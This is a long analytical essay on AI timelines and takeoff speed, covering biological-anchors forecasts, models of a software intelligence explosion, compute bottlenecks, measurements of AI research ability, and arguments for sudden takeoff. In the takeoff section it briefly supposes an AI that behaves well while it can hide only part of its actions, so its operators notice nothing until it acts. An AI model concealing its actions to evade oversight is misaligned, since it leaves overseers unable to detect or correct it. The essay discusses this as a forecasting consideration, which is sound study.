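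In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that compute for the largest training runs was growing more than fourfold a year, a rate that chips, power and even the size of the economy will not support beyond this decade. Progress after 2030 would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have found the easy improvements, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters". On this view, AGI comes either fairly soon or possibly much later, and each year without it after 2030 should push the forecast further out.

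A slowdown in growth matters most to someone who holds the strong version. If scale is all that is missing, halving both growth rates in the illustration moves the date of general AI from 3.7 years away to 7.3. If general AI also needs an idea that will take eight years to find, the same slowdown doesn't change the date unless the search for that idea needs large experiments. Some searches probably do, because some methods may show their advantage only at large scale.

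### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She based the compute required on six "biological anchors", which are different estimates of how much computation it took to produce a human brain, or would take to train a network with a brain's processing power. The weights and medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI. The last two columns show when effective compute would reach each anchor if it had grown steadily from GPT-3's level at 3.6× or 10.7× a year.

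| Anchor | Operations, with 2020 methods | Weight | Year at 3.6× | Year at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2028 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2035 | 2028 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 2037 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2040 | 2031 |
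| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% | 2044 | 2033 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra gave a 10% chance that every anchor was too low. She expected growth to slow after 2025, with efficiency doubling every two to three years, the price of compute halving every two and a half years, and spending doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her median date for a transformative model was 2052, and she gave about an 8% chance of one before 2030.

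The two growth rates in the table come from Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Cotra's model, like a later version by Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, but from 2020 to 2025 it grew 10.7× a year. Both models were fairly close on spending and chip prices. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled each year. On a log scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between predicted and actual growth. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

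Cotra's efficiency figure was based mainly on a study of six image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a famous early network, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. That is slower than a tripling each year. Cotra assumed an even slower rate, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built yet. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the forecast.

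Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the frontier had many. Cotra may instead have been roughly right about new algorithms but left out other sources of efficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes also estimates about 30% a year for the core learning algorithm. Better data and gains that grow with scale would account for much of the rest. If so, the forecast went wrong more by treating efficiency as separate from compute and data than by underestimating human ingenuity.

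The table also shows that the anchors mattered much less than the growth rate. At 10.7× a year, effective compute takes about thirteen years to grow by the thirteen orders of magnitude that separate the lowest and highest anchors. The lowest anchor has already failed, since effective compute passed it around 2024 without an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method but conceded that it "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle. Setting up the right training data and tasks might take much longer, and a breakthrough in algorithms might make the huge training runs unnecessary. Karnofsky therefore used the forecast to rule out extreme views, and settled on at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. This is a sensible way to use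 a model that leaves out discoveries, but it left the early end of the range open to error. Karnofsky had little sympathy for putting the chance by 2036 above 50%, as many forecasters now do, and the compute figures behind that judgement assumed the same slow growth in efficiency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticised Cotra's forecast for ignoring new paradigms. He expected AI sooner than she did, because if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then. As Alexander notes, no such paradigm has appeared, but Yudkowsky was right to lean towards an earlier date than Cotra's.

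### "It needs new ideas, so it is far off"

Many people who hold the weak version or the new-paradigm view conclude that general AI must be distant. Alexander replied to them later in 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He grants for the sake of argument that large language models will never become general AI, and asks how long the next big enough advance should take.

His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the last comparable advance was a years ago, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between that advance and the next. Then

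chance of the next advance within t years = t / (a + t)

The chance reaches 25% when t = a/3 and 50% when t = a. The Transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point comes after a little over five years. These dates are about as early as the ones believers in language models give. Even someone sure that general AI needs a new paradigm should therefore take seriously the possibility that it arrives by the early 2030s.

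The result depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers), which he dates to 1967, and reasoning models, from 2024 by his dating. He does the calculation only for the middle two rows below.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
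| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 67% |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 6% |

Alexander chose the middle rows because prominent sceptics, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, usually think AI went wrong with language models but still expect deep learning to play some part. That is a fair answer to those two, but not to someone who thinks deep learning itself is the mistake.

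Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that the calculation uses a single data point. In 2018 the same rule would have given even odds of another Transformer within a year. The distribution has such a long tail that its average is infinite, and even in the Transformer row there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Others defended the rule as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but we also know when the earlier advances came. On Alexander's list, a gap of 43 years is followed by gaps of seven, five and two. This looks like acceleration, and the number of researchers has certainly grown. But the recent entries are smaller changes than deep learning was, and a list made in 2026 is likely to include minor advances from the 2020s while omitting those from the 1970s.

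General AI might also need more than one advance. Lindy's formula also follows from assuming that advances come at random, at a constant rate that nobody knows. On that assumption, the chance of at least n advances within t years is

(t / (a + t))^n

Demis Hassabis thought one or two more big innovations would probably be necessary. By this formula, if two advances as big as the Transformer are necessary rather than one, the chance takes nine years to reach 25% instead of three, and the chance by 2030 falls from 31% to 9%.

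An invention also takes time to put to use. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the machines. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried out the proposals they already had. This seems too quick, since Patel counted two years from the release of GPT-4 to that of o1, even though the idea behind o1, training models on problems with checkable answers, sounds simple. One commenter thought 6 to 12 months was more realistic, and that the delay would be partly hidden because companies could keep improving their old models with post-training. Another expected investment to collapse. Alexander answered that people want more of the existing systems anyway, but agreed that a halt of several years would hurt the economy.

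Smaller laboratories that can't compete on scale already have a strong incentive to try those proposals. None of them has overtaken the leaders, which suggests that no replacement is ready to use, though they could miss a method that works best at large scale.

Alexander's argument still refutes the inference it was aimed at, because a missing idea adds a wait of unknown length, which could be short. Patel reasoned this way. In the 2025 essay, Patel called the inability of models to learn on the job a "huge huge problem" with no obvious solution, yet gave even odds of a solution by 2032, and has since shortened that estimate. The argument can't show that 25% is the right number, and that number is the chance of an advance, not of general AI.

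### Reading a date off a smooth curve

Believers in scale can make the opposite mistake. One contributor to a discussion on Astral Codex Ten reasoned that AI will gain 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective compute by the end of the decade, and should therefore improve about as much as it had in the past three years. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it predicts general AI only if we assume that one more improvement of that size is enough. Loss curves don't show whether it is, so R has to come from another source.

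At present growth rates, each extra factor of ten in R adds only 11 months, which may be why people overlook the assumption. If compute stopped growing but efficiency still tripled every year, each factor of ten would add over two years. Under the weak version, no value of R is large enough for the present method, even if the loss keeps following its curve.

Measures of ability are a somewhat better basis for a date, because people can at least argue about which level matters. Alexander reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI could begin seriously improving itself once it handles tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, going from three weeks to three months would take about 15 months, a much narrower range than the anchors gave. However, he warns that the threshold in practice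 may be a quite different length on METR's scale, because METR tests models on software tasks, and a model that can finish a month of programming may not be able to do a month of every other kind of work.

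## Models of AI research done by AI

An AI system that can do months of programming can also do much of the work of improving AI. If it finds better algorithms, its successor will be more capable or cheaper to run, and will find still more of them. When this progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion. People who model it hold hardware fixed because software improvements feed back into research so quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

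When AI systems do AI research, each improvement adds research capacity that can help produce the next. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the added capacity outweighs the growing difficulty.

### The threshold

Let Q be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let A be the efficiency of that software. A common assumption is that

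A = Q^r

where r is the return to research. If r = 1, doubling the total research ever done doubles efficiency. If r = 2, it quadruples efficiency.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to A:

dQ/dt = k · A = k · Q^r

Dividing by Q gives a growth rate of k · Q^(r−1). If r = 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the rate rises as research accumulates, and growth is faster than exponential. If r is less than 1, the rate falls, and progress slows but never stops.

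In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate that Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 5.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 years |
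| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.3 years |

The change at r = 1 is less abrupt than the word "explosion" suggests. A loop just below this threshold could still transform software within a few years, because the gains shrink slowly. Above the threshold, the formula eventually breaks down. With r = 1.9, it implies infinitely many doublings in 16 months, and therefore infinite efficiency. Real software has limits, so r must fall below 1 at some point, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

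Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* presents an early formal model of takeoff that covers all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and rising spending on compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in the economy and in research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Acceleration therefore begins while people still do part of the work, and the length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs for the last tasks than for the early ones. Like the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, the model assumes that enough effective compute will produce general AI, but it counts better algorithms as a substitute for chips.

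Later work narrowed the question to software. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add three quantities to r: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the productivity lost when many researchers work in parallel. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focused on r. They concluded from the empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They relied heavily on earlier estimates of r from several areas of software, and the published values lie on both sides of 1, so they concluded only that an explosion is plausible.

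Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above the threshold. To measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield, a method that can miss contributors from neighbouring fields.

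Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They write the model as

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is current research effort, β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more people do it. In this notation r = λ/β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, which is hard to believe of people who often duplicate one another's work. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

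Another difficulty is that the estimates of r measure reductions in the compute needed to *train* a model of a given ability, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to *use* one. Nobody knows whether research is equally effective at reducing both.

### How fixed compute can cap progress

Labour would be plentiful after full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than present models, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. But AI research also requires experiments, and the 20 million would have to share the same chips to run them.

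Economists describe such situations with a constant-elasticity production function. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, then effective research effort is

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. F then approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K and cannot exceed it, however many researchers there are. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

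| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 14× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 250,000× | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the threshold for each case. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute and the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1−γ) · r > 1, so a compute weight γ of one half doubles the required r. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. A constant team of human researchers would then also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Research speed is capped when σ is below 1, but progress could still accelerate sharply before reaching the cap. At σ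 = 0.8, research could go up to 16 times as fast, an enormous change even without a feedback loop.

They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, as expected if the two inputs can easily replace each other. The estimate was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

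Whitfill and Wu's answer reversed when they changed what they counted as an input. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, because many ideas that work in small networks fail in big ones. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages as models grew. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't ease this constraint, because they make experiments and frontier runs more efficient by the same factor.

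Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong because the assumption keeps the number of such experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

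Even the middle case, σ = 1, is unfavourable to an explosion if compute has a large weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider this case with compute responsible for about two-thirds of research output. This cuts the effective return to research roughly threefold, which would lower their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, below 1.

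AI researchers might find ways around the cap. They could learn to predict the results of large experiments from smaller ones, as scaling laws already make possible for the loss. This would have the same effect as having more chips. Training runs are another obstacle because they can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round of research could take less time than the last.

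Some research tasks may resist automation, and these can limit progress just as compute can. If people must still do a tenth of the work and every part is essential, making the other nine-tenths instantaneous speeds up the whole only tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: getting more AI labour from the same chips (efficiency) and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do (capability). Running more copies of a system that can't choose a good research question still leaves that choice to people.

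### Whether the gains came from ideas or from scale

Compute matters for large training runs as well as for experiments. An algorithm may improve performance only in a very large training run, so additional researchers could invent it but not benefit from it without enough compute. Whether past progress came from ideas or from scale therefore affects how much automated research could achieve on fixed hardware. If it came from ideas that would have worked on any machine, millions of AI researchers could produce more of them, but if it came from running a few old ideas on ever larger machines, the researchers would mostly have to wait for more chips.

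Under the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, AI can reach the level of a human researcher without a new idea. Automated research on fixed hardware could then speed up progress only by making the known method more efficient, and much of that gain may depend on scale. Under the weak version, new ideas matter more, so automated researchers could accomplish more. But present methods may level off before AI can do the research needed to find the missing idea, and people might have to find it themselves.

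In its 2026 analysis of software progress, Epoch AI argues that the usual models confuse these sources of progress. The models relate the historical gain in efficiency to research effort, sometimes together with the compute used in experiments, but companies were also enlarging their training runs over the same years. If part of the gain appeared only because the runs grew, the models wrongly attribute that part to research effort. Chan and colleagues agree that this biases r upwards.

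Suppose, for example, that research effort and efficiency both triple every year. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 1, so r appears to be 1. But if half of the logarithmic gain in efficiency would not have happened without growth in compute, the true r with fixed hardware is 0.5.

Forethought's pretraining figures imply a factor of about one half, since the 155-fold gain with compute frozen at 10^18 operations is half of the full 21,400-fold gain on a log scale. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would bring them to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold. The correction is rough because their estimates come from three subfields, while Forethought's figures come from small language-model experiments. Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from a single invention, the Transformer.

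Another correction raises r. The earlier estimates assumed that software became three times as efficient each year. Ho's newer guess of about ten times a year would raise r several-fold, according to Epoch AI's analysis, though the simple ratio of growth rates gives slightly more than a doubling. After weighing both corrections, Ho finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15%. Better data might also get around the bottleneck. AI could improve models without larger training runs by building better practice problems for reinforcement learning, unless the value of those problems also depends on scale.

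Forethought argues that scale-dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because, as just described, progress at constant compute was slower than it seemed, and the future will probably resemble the past. But scale-dependence also gives us less reason to expect that resemblance, which could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth having, there might be much more to discover at 10^32 operations than at 10^27. AI researchers who started work on a large, fixed stock of hardware could then find many improvements that nobody had previously been able to use.

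The level at which hardware stops growing could matter as much as the fact that it stops. A discovery like the Transformer, whose value grew with scale, would bring its full gain at once if AI made it on today's hardware. Calculations that freeze compute at 10^18 operations assume less compute than automated researchers would start with. But nobody has shown that a comparable discovery is available at today's scale.

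Researchers may also have found algorithms that work well at large scales because that is what companies were paying for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a laboratory with fixed compute would look for different algorithms, as academic groups with small budgets already do. On this account, past progress made while compute was growing is weak evidence of how well AI could do with fixed compute. The argument would be stronger if academic groups had found improvements at constant compute that rival the Transformer.

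### Is the loop strong enough now?

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. These figures don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result.

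*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by researchers at METR and several universities, turns the question into a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

"Gain" here means proportional growth. The paper measures capability on Epoch AI's general index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It sets the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the last number at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and index scores. With these values, the loop sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

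To calculate the actual figure, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a number the paper considers too high. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 to Opus 4.8, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. By this calculation, the loop was below the threshold, though probably getting stronger.

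The threshold is very uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho believes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7% per point, less than the estimated 9%. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the figure the paper gives for pretraining at small scale, the required gain rises to 42%. Whether the loop is already above the threshold or far below it therefore depends on the same unresolved question of whether past progress came from ideas or from scale.

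Direct tests avoid some of these assumptions. In July 2026, METR reported an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR gave AI agents money to spend on their own computation and on experiments, and compared the resulting speed-ups with what human effort would have cost. It estimated from interviews with leading contestants that each 1% speed-up takes about $2,500 of human labour. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would achieve equal results, with the agent achieving more only at smaller budgets.

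*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much earlier than people's did. Opus 4.8 achieved a lasting speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. A second agent of the same kind would probably find the same easy improvements, so doubling the number of agents wouldn't double the gains. If this applied to AI research in general, the millions of automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would add much less than one would expect from their number. But the result comes from a contest on one heavily optimised problem, and both models are several releases old.

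Newer models did better on a different kind of test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure experimental research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It has eight new research tasks, including choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This separated the skill of choosing experiments from the skill of programming. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

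Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the compute the expert needed to reach a given score by the compute the model needed. A result of 2 means the model reached the score in half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5's result was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

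Among leading models, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of a change in pace. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, while their advantage in the quality of their final results has grown more slowly.

The tasks also provided a clear score for every attempt, which real research often lacks. In versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, the ratio for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had the score available, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage.

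Better taste makes each hour of experimental compute more productive, which loosens the compute bottleneck directly. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with the threshold of 0.154 from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On the recent trend, each point on the capability index makes experimental compute about 15.1% more productive. If s is the share of research spending that goes to experiments, u the share that goes to running AI researchers, and g the gain in those researchers' productivity per point, the condition is approximately

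0.151 · s + g · u > 0.154

With full automation, s and u sum to 1, and the loop sustains itself for almost any split between them if g is above about 0.21. Existing estimates of g range from 0.15 to 0.3. If people still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Putting the same trend into the AI Futures Project's model raises the probability of an explosion driven by taste alone from 51% to 88%.

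Both results assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it did on these eight tasks. An H100 running at full speed for 40 hours performs little more than 10^20 operations, about a millionth of what the largest training runs use. An algorithm that helps only at large scale would show no benefit in such an experiment, so the test measures the kind of research that depends least on scale. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. Models with higher scores more often combined or modified known methods.

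The experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original than AI under these conditions. A limit of forty hours and one chip favors the efficient use of known methods. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that AI can invent in mathematics. TasteVal was too small to show whether AI can also invent learning algorithms, whose value may become clear only after an expensive training run.

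## Could a new algorithm make takeoff sudden?

If somebody, human or AI, did invent a much better learning algorithm, whether anyone would see the consequences coming would depend on which of three things changed gradually: the loss, AI's abilities, or AI's effects on the world. Forecasters have good evidence about the loss, some about abilities, and very little about effects, which matter most in a takeoff.

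### Loss, abilities and effects

No one can predict from a loss curve which abilities a model will gain next. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen extrapolated GPT-3's loss curve, asked what a model further along it would be able to do, and answered "I don't know". The essay also suggests how an ability might jump. A model may switch from memorising sums to using a real procedure for addition in a sudden phase transition, and the overall loss would hardly change because sums make up so little of the text.

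In a written debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed whether a loss curve would show anything unusual when a model acquired the "core of generality", Yudkowsky's term for whatever lets people master subjects their ancestors never met. Yudkowsky responded by asking whether the curves jump when researchers switch to Transformers, and Christiano thought they hardly did. Yudkowsky argued that a dangerous new method might make little difference on the usual tasks at first, while improving much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

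The effects of an AI's abilities can change less smoothly than the abilities themselves. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones, so N neutrons become N · k^n after n generations. A reactor that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if k is 0.999, but about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A small, smooth adjustment could move the reactor from one value of k to the other. The feedback loop of automated research has a similar threshold.

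Other thresholds lie outside the technology. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything, so its operators might notice no change until it acts. Regulation can also delay the effects of AI. Yudkowsky argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would help very little, because approval takes up most of the remaining time. He expects the world economy to grow at its usual pace until an AI is capable enough to bypass such obstacles, and then to end abruptly.

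Gradual progress can still be fast. Progress is continuous in Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, yet it takes only about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has a continuous surface but is very steep.

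The strong version of the scaling hypothesis therefore supports a gradual takeoff only if several other conditions hold. Important abilities must improve steadily as the loss falls, without long plateaus and sudden leaps. Developers must scale up in small steps. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a large one, and Branwen expected another scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times to follow. Developers must also deploy the intermediate models where other people can see what they do. Finally, there must be no threshold at which a slight gain in ability produces an enormous gain in influence. Christiano, who defends gradual takeoff, accepts that it depends on the size of the steps. He told Yudkowsky that their views would be closer if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research over its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

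### Idle hardware, then and now

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for physics simulations. Researchers would have to wait until that much power cost about $1,000. Branwen thinks this prediction came true. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each.

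By 2020 the hardware overhang had a different cause. GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, and Branwen estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which Google could easily have afforded. Branwen wrote that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human", since few people with money believed in the method. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, no rival had built a comparable model with even a tenth as many parameters.

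An overhang like this disappears as companies spend more on the known method. Once they are spending all they can, little hardware is left for that method to take over suddenly. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the largest training runs now use roughly 300 times as many. That increase took six years, and the public could try many models along the way. It would have been more abrupt if one company had put all its money into scaling in 2020.

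A new algorithm would arrive when huge data centres are already built and running. Companies keep building them because existing models earn money, whether or not those models lead to general AI. If general AI also needs a new idea, then the later someone has that idea, the more machines there will be to use it on.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues first put at 725× for the 2023 frontier, emerged only as compute budgets grew. A discovery of the same size on today's hardware could bring the whole gain at once, equivalent to nearly five years of growth in compute at the recent rate of 4.1× a year. Progress could therefore be less smooth under the weak version than under the strong version, even if the weak version also means that general AI arrives later.

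A new algorithm would not necessarily make takeoff sudden. The missing idea might come in several pieces, or it might need data or chips that nobody has yet. The reasoning models of 2024 are a mild example of a new method for which the hardware already existed. The extra training cost little at first and visibly sped up progress, but it did not produce anything close to a sudden takeoff.

### Byrnes's route to a sudden takeoff

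Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a much more extreme case. He starts from the new-paradigm view, believing that language models will never do by themselves what groups of people can, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He works out what would follow from this belief but doesn't argue for it in the essay.

Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards the whole as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome. Our brains had little time to evolve after we split from chimpanzees, yet humans used the same design to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but anyone who fully understood it could write a program that did the same things.

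Byrnes then guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a program to human level and run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Today's largest training runs use 5,000 times that many operations. He also expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these systems. Much of the argument depends on his guess about compute, which rests on his opinions about what the brain calculates. He defends those opinions elsewhere.

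Byrnes's estimate of the research effort is even more unusual. He expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0–30 more person-years of work to make it superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.

The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. Byrnes argues that anything that kept a brain-like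 system from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing things that language models can't. The system would therefore seem to have little practical importance until it was nearly finished.

This gives a takeoff of zero to two years. Byrnes expects researchers to train a system to adult human level on something like ten H100 chips in perhaps a couple of weeks. That roughly matches his compute figure, which ten H100s at full speed would take a little over three weeks to reach. At the short end of his range, one training run would take the new method from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence.

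None of this requires AI that improves itself. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

People who expect a software intelligence explosion usually think that AI is hard to improve (its "recalcitrance" is high) and getting harder, but that automated researchers will multiply the effort that goes into improving it (the "optimisation power"). Byrnes predicts a sudden takeoff even without more effort, because he expects the new kind of AI to be easy to improve. He thinks that by the time it was excellent at AI research, it would be excellent at everything else too, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short process. He also doubts that anyone would deploy the early versions, since engineers could spend the same time making them much better. If nobody deployed them, even a gradual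 improvement in abilities would have no gradual effect on the world.

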